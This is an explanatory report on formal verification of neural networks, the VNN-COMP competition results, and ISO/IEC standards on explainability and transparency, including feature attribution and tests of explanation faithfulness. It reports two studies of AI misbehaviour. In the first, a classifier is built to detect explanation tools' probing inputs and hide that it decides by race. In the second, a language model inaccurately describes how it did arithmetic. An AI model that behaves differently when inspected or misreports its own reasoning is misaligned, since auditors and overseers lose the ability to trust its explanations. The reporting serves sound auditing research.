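| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary, and is that within the threshold? | y moves by at most 0.4, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 |
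| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most, and is that order acceptable? | x₂ has three times the effect of x₁ |
| Reachability | Can a system that the network controls get into certain states over many steps? | None, because there is no environment to act on |

For stability, the organisation has to define the domain, the possible outputs and the property it expects. For sensitivity, it has to define the domain and the thresholds. (A note to the definition of sensitivity seems backwards, because it describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input changes in an informative way.) These clauses set no minimum size for the domain, so an organisation could prove stability for input changes of 0.001 and still conform.

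The rules on relevance are mostly recommendations, because experts can disagree about which order of relevance is acceptable. It can be proved mathematically that the pixels on the wheels did most to produce the label "car", but not that wheels are a good reason for it. ISO/IEC suggests settling such disputes by vote. Reachability requires a model of the environment as well as the network, so a proof that an aircraft never reaches a collision depends on how accurately the environment model describes how aircraft move.

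### Four kinds of method

A solver looks for an input that breaks the requirement. For the small network, it would search the region for values of x₁ and x₂ that make y zero or less. Any such values are a counterexample, and showing that none exist proves that the network meets the requirement. Two common kinds are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, and mixed-integer linear programming solvers, which use a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU is active. Both can be complete for piecewise linear networks, which ISO/IEC described in 2023 as the majority of current networks.

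Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of values at each layer with a simpler shape that encloses it. Intervals are the simplest choice. Zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides, also record how different values depend on the same input. On the small network, a zonotope would give the exact range for y, from 0.1 to 0.9. The method is sound and fast, but on larger networks the enclosure is usually looser, so the result is often inconclusive.

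Engineers can sometimes resolve an inconclusive result by splitting the problem, which is called branch and bound. Here, they can cut the range of x₁ into four strips, each 0.1 wide. In the worst strip, from 0.8 to 0.9, h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ is at most 1.1, so y is at least 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05. The other three strips give higher minimums, so plain interval arithmetic now proves what it could not prove for the whole region at once.

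Reachability analysis follows a set of possible states through time. At each step, the network outputs an action for every state in the set, a model of the environment gives the next states, and the analysis checks whether any of them are failure states. If the environment is partly random, the result is a probability of reaching a failure state.

Model checking explores a model's states to check whether the requirement holds in them. The standard defines "model checking" as "formal expression of a theory", which describes a model rather than the checking. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, can have infinitely many states. Engineers can train a finite "shadow model" that approximates the network and check that instead, but the result applies to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

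### How large a network can the tools handle?

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property to check and a time limit, such as 20 seconds for a sentence classifier or 8 minutes for a traffic-sign network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It computes linear bounds on the network's outputs and tightens them using branch and bound.

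| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Proofs by the winner | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Images, with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
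| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has 138 million, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel change. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, and no tool proved anything about them, although the best of them labels 96% of German test signs correctly. (That benchmark covers only three images per network.)

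The winner's 94% is not the chance of success for a new product. The winner solved every case involving sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which make up nearly a third of the total, and its share falls to 91% without them. Participants also voted on which benchmarks to include in the regular track, and the winning team had proposed seven of the 24, though it had removed easy cases from several of its benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that represents what a non-expert could manage, solved 46%.

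*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular benchmarks for 2025. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 92% of the cases and gave no wrong answers.

Eight of the 13 tools reported at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one such case. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision-transformer cases, and the organisers accepted them because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to notice. Since ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks, there is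 some reason to doubt its 200 proofs. Ladner and colleagues list making tools output their proofs as a longer-term goal. Until tools do so, a manufacturer that depends on a proof would be safer repeating it with a second tool.

One benchmark tests soundness by hiding counterexamples where ordinary attacks rarely search. SuperSimple, which uses projected gradient descent, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. This supports the earlier criticism of testing by attack, since a developer who relied on that attack alone would have missed 45 false properties.

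### Why do proofs get harder with size?

In the small network, both units were active throughout the region, which left a single linear formula to check. If a unit is active for some inputs and not for others, a complete method may have to consider both cases. With k such units, there can be 2ᵏ combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 units, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools can still check such networks because most units are usually either active throughout the region or inactive throughout it, and because a good bound can rule out many combinations at once. The competition includes networks that participants rewrote so that more units are active for some inputs and not for others, without changing what the networks compute. The winner still solved all 120 cases in that benchmark, but SuperSimple solved 52.

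Splitting the inputs also scales badly. Cutting x₁ into four strips was enough for the small network, but cutting each of n inputs into four gives 4ⁿ boxes, which is far too many to check for a photograph.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that no method will be fast on every network. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed a benchmark that turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that meets them all. Each variable becomes an input to the network. Half of the network evaluates the conditions, and the other half rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and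 no known method does. The winner solved all 100 of these cases, but the puzzles had at most 100 variables.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, add another difficulty because their self-attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input, so the network no longer breaks up into linear pieces. ISO/IEC calls these layers the hardest part of a transformer to verify. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 cases unsolved.

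Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers in this way for the competition. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% stay correct when every pixel value changes by up to two brightness steps. A version trained for eight steps labels 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN found proofs for 35.5%. Widening the two-step network raised its accuracy to 85.4%, but the share with a proof fell to 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many cases.

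Network size is less of a problem in safety-critical equipment, where many networks are small. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some cases took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Seven tools solved all 62 cases for a set of networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. One of the properties tested is that the estimate must stay within an expected range when the sensor readings do, which means more to an engineer than a limit on pixel changes. Solving a case can also mean disproving the property, and 17 of the 62 cases ended in a counterexample.

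A small network can also filter the inputs to a large one, but then the proof covers only the filter. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. The designers paraphrased each sentence, added typing errors, and drew a box around the resulting lists. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 boxes safe. A new paraphrase could still fall outside its box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

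### Does a proof about pixels cover fog or a new camera?

A proof that a network tolerates small changes to each pixel usually does not cover a change such as fog. If fog mixes every pixel with light grey, a pixel value p becomes (1 − t)p + 0.8t, where t is the density of the fog. With t = 0.3, a black pixel goes from 0 to 0.24, or about 61 brightness steps, while Kaulen's proofs cover changes of two or eight steps. Enlarging the region to 61 steps would not help, because every pixel could change independently and the region would include vast numbers of images that look nothing like fog. A network that handles fog perfectly would almost certainly fail on some of them.

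A new camera changes the colours, sharpness and lens distortion, so its images are not small variations on the old ones. A local proof does not cover them, because it applies only to the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, all of which came from the old camera.

Engineers can instead prove robustness to the fog itself. They put a layer in front of the network that computes the foggy picture from t, so the verifier has one input to vary instead of 150,528. In the small network, the stability limit was 0.25 when the inputs could change independently, but it is higher when they must change together. If both inputs shift by the same amount s, as when a whole picture gets brighter, then y = 0.5 − s, so the network is stable up to s = 0.5.

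Tools can already handle some semantic perturbations of this kind, which are changes that have a meaning in the real world. One benchmark in the report by Ladner and colleagues uses a generative model that slants handwritten digits, and the winning tool solved all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs. The guarantee covers the slanted digits that the model can draw, which may differ from the ones people write. A guarantee for fog would have the same limit, because the formula above adds equal fog to near and distant objects, while real fog hides distant objects more.

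Another benchmark concerns camera movement on indoor robots. The winner proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and any real robot shakes more than that. The benchmark also converts each movement into a separate range for every pixel so that the tools can read it. A proof is still valid after this conversion, but a counterexample may be a picture that no camera movement could produce.

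### Changed arithmetic can void a proof

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Suppose a manufacturer puts the small network on a chip that rounds every input to the nearest quarter. The proof above covered the input (0.8, 0.2), where y was 0.1. The chip rounds this input to (0.75, 0.25), which gives h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 1 and y = 0. The answer is no longer class A, even though the proof contained no mistake. Real chips round much more finely, but running a large network involves many rounding steps, and the errors can add up.

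The competition faced the same problem when it checked counterexamples. The organisers ran each one in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample satisfied the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the result did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can change with the details of how the software runs.

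There are two ways to deal with rounding. A verification tool can allow for rounding errors in its bounds, and PyRAT's developers say their tool does this on ordinary processors. Engineers can also verify the program that will run on the device instead of the idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs with known answers for this approach, ranging from single units to whole networks. In either case, the proof covers only one version of the network on one type of arithmetic, so a manufacturer that converts its network from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers has to verify it again. ISO/IEC accordingly includes deployment among the stages where formal methods should be used.

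### Certificates that hold with high probability

When an exact proof is out of reach, a probabilistic certificate may still be possible. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each number in each copy, and returns the network's most common answer. A small change to the input shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the shares of the different answers cannot change much. If the top answer has a probability p of more than one half, no change smaller than

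R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values.

For example, with σ = 0.25, suppose the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a road image "pedestrian". By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so R = 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. This guarantee covers attacks as well as noise, and it works for a network of any size or design. But a change of 0.69 spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers alters each by less than half a brightness step. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the product must run its network many times per image, which may be too slow for a car.

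Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but takes less computation. NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, use it for networks that are too large for their exact methods. In its simplest form, an engineer draws 999 random inputs from the region and records the smallest margin by which the right answer outscores the others. One more random input is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that its margin is below the recorded one is at most one in 1,000. As with the random-noise tests, this guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, and it covers sensor noise only if the random inputs resemble the real noise.

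## What must an explanation show, and can it be tested?

A proof can show that a lender's network would still reject an applicant if her income were slightly higher, but it doesn't explain the rejection. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the explainability specification published in September 2025, describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which ones suit which people and purposes.

### Who needs the explanation?

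TS 6254 covers the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, data providers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects" (the people a decision affects). One explanation rarely serves them all, and even one person may need more than one. For example, a judge needs to know how a bail-risk tool works in general when deciding whether to use it, and how far to trust a particular score when a defendant is in court.

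For the lender's network, the differences might look like this:

| Person | Objective | A useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults, and decide whether to release the network | A blank job field enters the network as 0 years |
| Loan officer | Decide how far to rely on a score, and justify acting on it | Few past applicants had an income this high, so the score is less reliable |
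| Applicant | Understand the result and change it | Debts below €6,000 would have led to approval |
| Auditor | Check that the network decides for permitted reasons | Changing the postcode almost never changes the answer |

A person may fit more than one row. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which the supposed groups overlapped. The interviewees wanted both local and global explanations, and some link between the two. The lender's auditor would need that link because averages can hide effects on individuals. If a postcode adds 0.2 to the predicted risk of half the applicants and subtracts 0.2 from that of the other half, its average effect is zero.

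ISO/IEC TS 6254 accepts that an explanation for someone who wants to act on a decision "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". This does little harm if a lender's neural network rejects an applicant for several reasons and the lender tells her only one that she can change. But TS 6254 also accepts justifications that played no part in the decision. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high may spend two years paying them off, then be rejected again because the network's real reason was her postcode.

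*GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, separates two requirements. A claim about how a model behaves may need causal evidence, and the explanation must make sense to the person who receives it. A lender can meet both by leaving out causes that the applicant cannot use, as long as the causes it gives are real.

### How TS 6254 sorts the methods

TS 6254 distinguishes four technical approaches. Empirical analysis studies a system's behaviour from its results, for example by sorting its errors or by removing a component and measuring the effect. Post-hoc methods analyse a finished model. Inherently interpretable components are parts that people can read directly. In the fourth approach, developers design the system or its task so that the system produces reasons along with the answer, for instance by training it to output a written rationale.

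The specification also covers how generic a method is. Some methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Others need access to its gradients or internal layers, so an auditor cannot apply them to what ISO/IEC calls a closed box, where only the outputs are accessible. Even an easily understood model, such as a scorecard with five rules, is a closed box to an auditor who can only query it through a website.

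### Is there a pass mark?

TS 6254 offers description and guidance, and it sets no minimum value for the two relevant measures it defines. One is behavioural accuracy, meaning how closely the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. The other is simulatability, people's ability to work through the information in their heads and arrive at the output. TS 6254 places the evaluation of explanations in the verification and validation stage, where it also covers how explanations can help evaluate the rest of the system. A supplier whose explanations match 70% of decisions can follow the specification just as well as one whose explanations match 99%. As guidance, it could only recommend a threshold, whereas the draft on statistical robustness tests requires an organisation to set its own.

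Companies have trouble filling this gap themselves. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, participants tried to write explainability requirements with three standard techniques, one based on structured sentences and two on diagrams. With all three, they struggled to turn people's needs into precise, testable requirements. Requirements written as sentences often overlapped with fairness, accountability and transparency. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), published eleven months after TS 6254, still reports a call for standards on how to build explainability into software.

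### What does a provider have to disclose?

An explanation of one rejection does not include what data the lender trained its network on or which uses of the network it advises against. ISO/IEC calls this kind of information transparency, and TS 6254 leaves it out of explainability. The four-level taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, covers it instead. ISO/IEC (2025) published that document as an International Standard in November.

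| Level | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, validation, comparison with alternatives |
| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, training procedure, data used, correctness |
| Dataset | Origin, biases, preparation, maintenance |

ISO/IEC 12792 does not require every provider to disclose all of this. CEN/CLC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the unmodified European edition, describes the elements as "useful to consider in at least some cases". An organisation can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each one. For example, it can withhold proprietary source code, or its data labellers' pay if disclosure would harm their privacy. A buyer who needs a particular element should therefore name it in the contract, since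 a general reference to ISO/IEC 12792 would not guarantee its disclosure.

The taxonomy is modular, so a company that builds a credit tool on an open general-purpose model can refer to the model's existing documentation and write its own for the tool. It can also omit the original developer's advice on unrelated uses, though it could hardly justify omitting a warning against credit scoring.

ISO/IEC standards are inconsistent about how far a provider must go to reach people. The general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, requires that appropriate information be "made available" to stakeholders, but TS 6254 replaced these words with "communicated". Information on a web page that no applicant visits fits "made available" better than "communicated".

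The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, described the draft transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, as a starting point for further work and not a detailed analysis of transparency. In an earlier description, the Hub compared the forms that could be based on the taxonomy to Google's Model Cards and IBM's FactSheets, which are standard summaries of a model or service.

Countries are adopting ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254 at different speeds. Members of CEN and CENELEC had until May 2026 to publish ISO/IEC 12792 as a national standard. Russia's GOST R 72515-2026 is based on a translation of it and took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026). In the United States, INCITS, the national committee for information technology standards, adopted TS 6254 unchanged.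 The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2026) listed 32 published AI standards in May 2026, including both published parts of the robustness series but neither ISO/IEC 12792 nor TS 6254.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution, the most common kind of post-hoc explanation, gives each input a share of the prediction. Suppose a network predicts an applicant's risk of default from income and debt. The prediction is 0.10 when neither is known, 0.20 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone and 0.60 with both. Feature attribution must divide the rise of 0.50 between income and debt.

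The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised one answer in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a team. It averages what each feature adds over every order in which the features could arrive:

- Income adds 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 if it comes first and 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20.
- Debt adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is 0.30.

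With n features, the Shapley share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The shares always add up to the whole rise, here 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.

A simpler method removes one feature at a time from the full prediction. Without income the risk falls from 0.60 to 0.30, so income gets 0.30. Without debt it falls to 0.20, so debt gets 0.40. These add up to 0.70, more than the whole rise, because income and debt have a joint effect. A low income raises the risk more for someone with large debts. The joint effect is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20. Removing features one at a time counts it in full for both, while the Shapley method gives half to each.

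Both results fit the definition of a feature-based explanation in TS 6254, so two lenders with the same network could tell the same applicant that her income accounts for 0.20 or 0.30 of her risk. With two features, both results rank the features in the same order, because the joint effect raises both by the same amount. With three features, the order can differ. Suppose the network also considers time at the current address, and a short stay adds 0.25 regardless of the other features. The full prediction is then 0.85.

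| Feature | Added alone | Shapley share | Removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Time at address | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Time at address ranks first, second or last, depending on the explanation method. If an applicant asked for the main reason, a lender using one method would cite her time at address, while a lender using another would cite her debts.

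Each method also requires a choice about what "not known" means, because a network usually needs a value for every input. One option is to fill the gap with values from randomly chosen applicants, which can create people who don't exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Another option is to draw the values from applicants who resemble this one in the known features. A postcode can then receive a share even if the network ignores it, because it helps to predict income. An auditor checking for discrimination by postcode could get opposite answers from the two options, and would need to know which one the supplier used.

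Exact Shapley shares also take a lot of computation. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, so common tools such as SHAP often estimate the shares from a sample of those subsets, which adds random error.

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they often encountered disagreement between explanation methods. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on tabular, text and image data, and found that the methods frequently disagreed about which features mattered most. The table above suggests that methods can disagree even when all are calculated correctly, because they measure different things.

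For images, attribution usually produces a map that highlights the most influential pixels. A bright patch on a face does not show whether the network reacted to the dimples, the skin colour or the lighting. Concept-based methods try to identify which feature mattered. One of them, TCAV, takes example pictures of a concept, such as hands or arches, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other pictures. It then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. Sereda-Kalinin and Vlasova, in a Russian review of explanation methods, value these methods because they explain at a higher semantic level. But testers only learn about concepts they thought to collect pictures for.

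### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result, such as "You would have got the loan if your debts had been below €6,000." It suits an applicant better than a list of how much each feature contributed to the result, because the feature that contributed most may be one she cannot change.

It is also much easier to check. The lender enters the changed application, runs the network once, and sees whether the answer is "approve". Checking that no smaller change would have worked is harder. This is the same mathematical problem as finding the nearest adversarial example, so formal verification tools can help. For the small network in the previous section, the proof that its answer is stable for every change below 0.25 also shows that (0.75, 0.25), where class A is lost, is a nearest counterfactual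 to (1, 0).

"Nearest" depends on how the lender compares different kinds of change. A €9,000 cut in debt and a €4,000 rise in income might both lead to approval, and no formula can determine which is easier for this applicant. Some counterfactuals, such as being ten years older, are useless to her. A true counterfactual can also become outdated. If the lender retrains its network while she is paying off her debts, €6,000 may no longer be enough, unless the lender has promised to honour that figure.

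### Models that people can read directly

An inherently interpretable model serves as its own explanation. Examples are a scorecard, a short list of rules, a small decision tree, and an additive model, which fits one curve per feature and adds up their values. Size matters as much as type, since a tree with four branches is simulatable in ISO/IEC's sense but one with five thousand is not.

The inputs have to be understandable too. If one of the five lines on a scorecard is a "behaviour score" that a neural network calculates from a customer's card payments, people can add up the lines but still can't follow the decision, because they can't see how the network produced that score.

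In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe what such a model can reveal. They trained additive models on records of pneumonia patients, and one curve linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Doctors could see the problem in the model and remove it. In a large network trained on the same records, the pattern could have stayed hidden unless somebody had thought to test for asthma.

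### Testing whether an explanation is true to the network

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highly and checks whether the prediction changes as much as it should. The two common versions favour different methods for the three-feature applicant. In the first, testers delete each feature on its own and compare the resulting falls in risk with the explanation's numbers. The removal method scores better because it calculates exactly those falls. In the second, testers delete the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and a faster fall counts as better. Both methods rank debt first, and deleting it lowers the risk from 0.85 to 0.45. The Shapley method ranks time at address second, and deleting that as well lowers the risk to 0.20. The removal method ranks income second, and deleting that instead lowers the risk only to 0.35, so the Shapley method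 scores better. A supplier who runs both tests could report only the one that favours its method.

Deletion also produces out-of-distribution inputs. If a grey square covers the pedestrian in a photograph, the network's score may fall because of the square rather than the missing pedestrian.

Testers can measure a global explanation's behavioural accuracy, which is how often it matches the network's decisions, but a high figure can mislead. If a network rejects 5% of applicants, the explanation "it approves everyone" matches 95% of its decisions and explains none of the rejections. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for approvals and rejections. Even full agreement would not show why the network made its decisions, because a rule about debt and a rule about postcode can reject the same applicants.

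Another test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. A map that shows what the network learned should then change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an early study in which several popular methods did poorly, applied this test to Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. It randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. The plain gradient and a method called Grad-CAM passed. Maps from another method, guided backpropagation, barely changed when the upper layers became random, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. In a second test, the study trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, although they did no better than chance on new images. Some methods gave similar maps for these networks and for properly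 trained ones.

The test has weaknesses. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in 2023 that strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive when the upper layers are randomized, so even a good map should keep some of its shape. A map that does not change at all still clearly fails, but the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

### Stable explanations, and rigged ones

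Testers check stability by making small changes to an input that leave the prediction almost the same, then measuring how much the explanation changes. They can also take an explanation method that uses random sampling and run it twice on the same input. If it gives debt as the main reason for an applicant's result in one run and income in the next, the explanation the applicant receives depends on chance.

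As with predictions, stability alone proves little, because a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would be stable. And if the network itself reacts sharply to a small change, a faithful explanation should change too. Testers therefore need to measure faithfulness and stability together. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) treats both as a baseline in its reading of the EU's AI Act, and scores explanation methods on how well they would serve each provision. Methods strong on both repeatedly ranked near the top, and methods that produce trees or rules did well where brevity mattered. The scores can help a company choose a method, but the company still needs to test it on its own network, because a method that works well on one model can fail on another.

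Ordinary stability tests also depend on the supplier being honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier to deceive two popular explanation tools, which both work by feeding a model many altered versions of an input. One experiment used the records of about 6,200 criminal defendants. The classifier judged real records by race alone. When a built-in detector recognised altered records, which often looked unnatural, the classifier switched to a feature unrelated to race. The explanations then tended to rank that feature first, although race had decided every real case. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test.

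Later methods make such tricks harder by creating more realistic inputs. A simpler defence is for an auditor to take real records, change only the race, and compare the answers. The detector cannot easily distinguish the altered records from real ones, and the comparison tests the decisions without relying on an explanation.

### Do explanations help people?

An explanation can be faithful and stable without helping anyone. *GFGE* notes that two people can take different meanings from the same display, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to test it on the people who will use it, and asking them whether they like it is not enough.

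Suppose a diagnosis tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, doctors follow it in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. If they reach the right diagnosis whenever they reject wrong advice, they get 70 + 10 = 80 cases right. With explanations, they follow it in 78 of the 80 and in 18 of the 20, so they get 78 + 2 = 80 right. Their trust in the tool, measured by how often they follow it, has risen from 80% to 96%, and they would probably rate the explanations well in a satisfaction survey, but they diagnose no more patients correctly.

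In experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. The March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) has an annex on such problems, with headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload.

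Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, in experiments with 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021). Those who saw a clear model with only two features were better at simulating it, meaning they could predict its output more accurately. But people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. So simulatability, which TS 6254 defines, is a poor substitute for measuring whether people make better decisions.

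### Reading the computation itself

Since these early studies, researchers have made progress on tracing the steps inside a network, which is a more direct approach. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the network with a larger set of units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and mapped which units influence which. Then they changed some of the units to check whether the map was right.

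When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers then swapped the Texas units for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap provides the kind of causal evidence that a rationale requires and most attribution maps lack.

The researchers also found that the model described its own method incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, with a carried 1. Under TS 6254's definitions, this description is a justification, because the school method is enough to reach 95, but not a rationale, because the network used a different method. Anyone who trains a system to write its own rationale, one of the methods that ISO/IEC lists, has to allow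 for this kind of error.

The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The work came out in the same month as the draft of TS 6254, so the specification is unlikely to reflect it. To use the method, an auditor would need access to the network's internals, which suppliers of closed systems do not usually give.

### Should high-stakes systems have to be interpretable?

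Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a network completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the network. Any other explanation is wrong for some people, who cannot tell that they are affected.

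This objection works well against a simple model that imitates the whole network, but less well against explanations that make a narrower claim. For example, "With debts below €6,000, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a network with a billion weights, and the lender can check it. So post-hoc explanations are not necessarily false, though many are untested.

Rudin also argues that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones on tables of meaningful features. Some good evidence comes from criminal justice, where American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on up to 137 features to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a linear model with two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right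 about 67% of the time. When the data contain this little information, using a complicated model deprives defendants of a readable rule without improving the predictions.

For images and speech, the argument mostly fails. No short list of rules about 150,528 pixel values will find a pedestrian in fog, and a ban on opaque models would mean using a worse detector or none. Accuracy can also matter for tabular data. For a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, lowering accuracy by one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions, and applicants who are wrongly rejected still don't get a loan, even if the scorecard is easy to understand. The apartment-price experiments count against the assumption that people will catch a model's mistakes just because they can read it.

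It seems most reasonable to make interpretable models the default for decisions about people based on tabular data, and to require anyone who wants an exception to justify it. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for applying American risk guidance in Canada, comes close to this by recommending that organisations choose interpretable models "where feasible given performance requirements". But organisations usually set those requirements themselves, so a developer who prefers a neural network can set them higher than an interpretable model can meet.

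A stricter rule would require the developer to build both models and publish the difference in accuracy, with its margin of error. Suppose a network and a scorecard each assess the same 2,000 past applicants. Only the network is right about 60 of them, and only the scorecard is right about another 40. The network leads by one percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to two points, which is a weak reason to give up a model that everyone can read. If a larger test confirms the lead and the developer keeps the network, the explanations should have to pass tests of faithfulness and stability on that network, and a trial with the people who will rely on them. The developer should set the limits for these tests and the trial in advance, as the robustness draft already requires for fog and noise. Any legal right to an explanation is a separate matter, because it can apply whichever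 model the lender picks.

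## What does EU law require, and are its standards ready?

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and it also requires robustness. Both rules apply mainly to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants and scoring people's credit. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a lift or a medical device. (Cars have their own type-approval laws, and most of these duties do not apply to them directly.)

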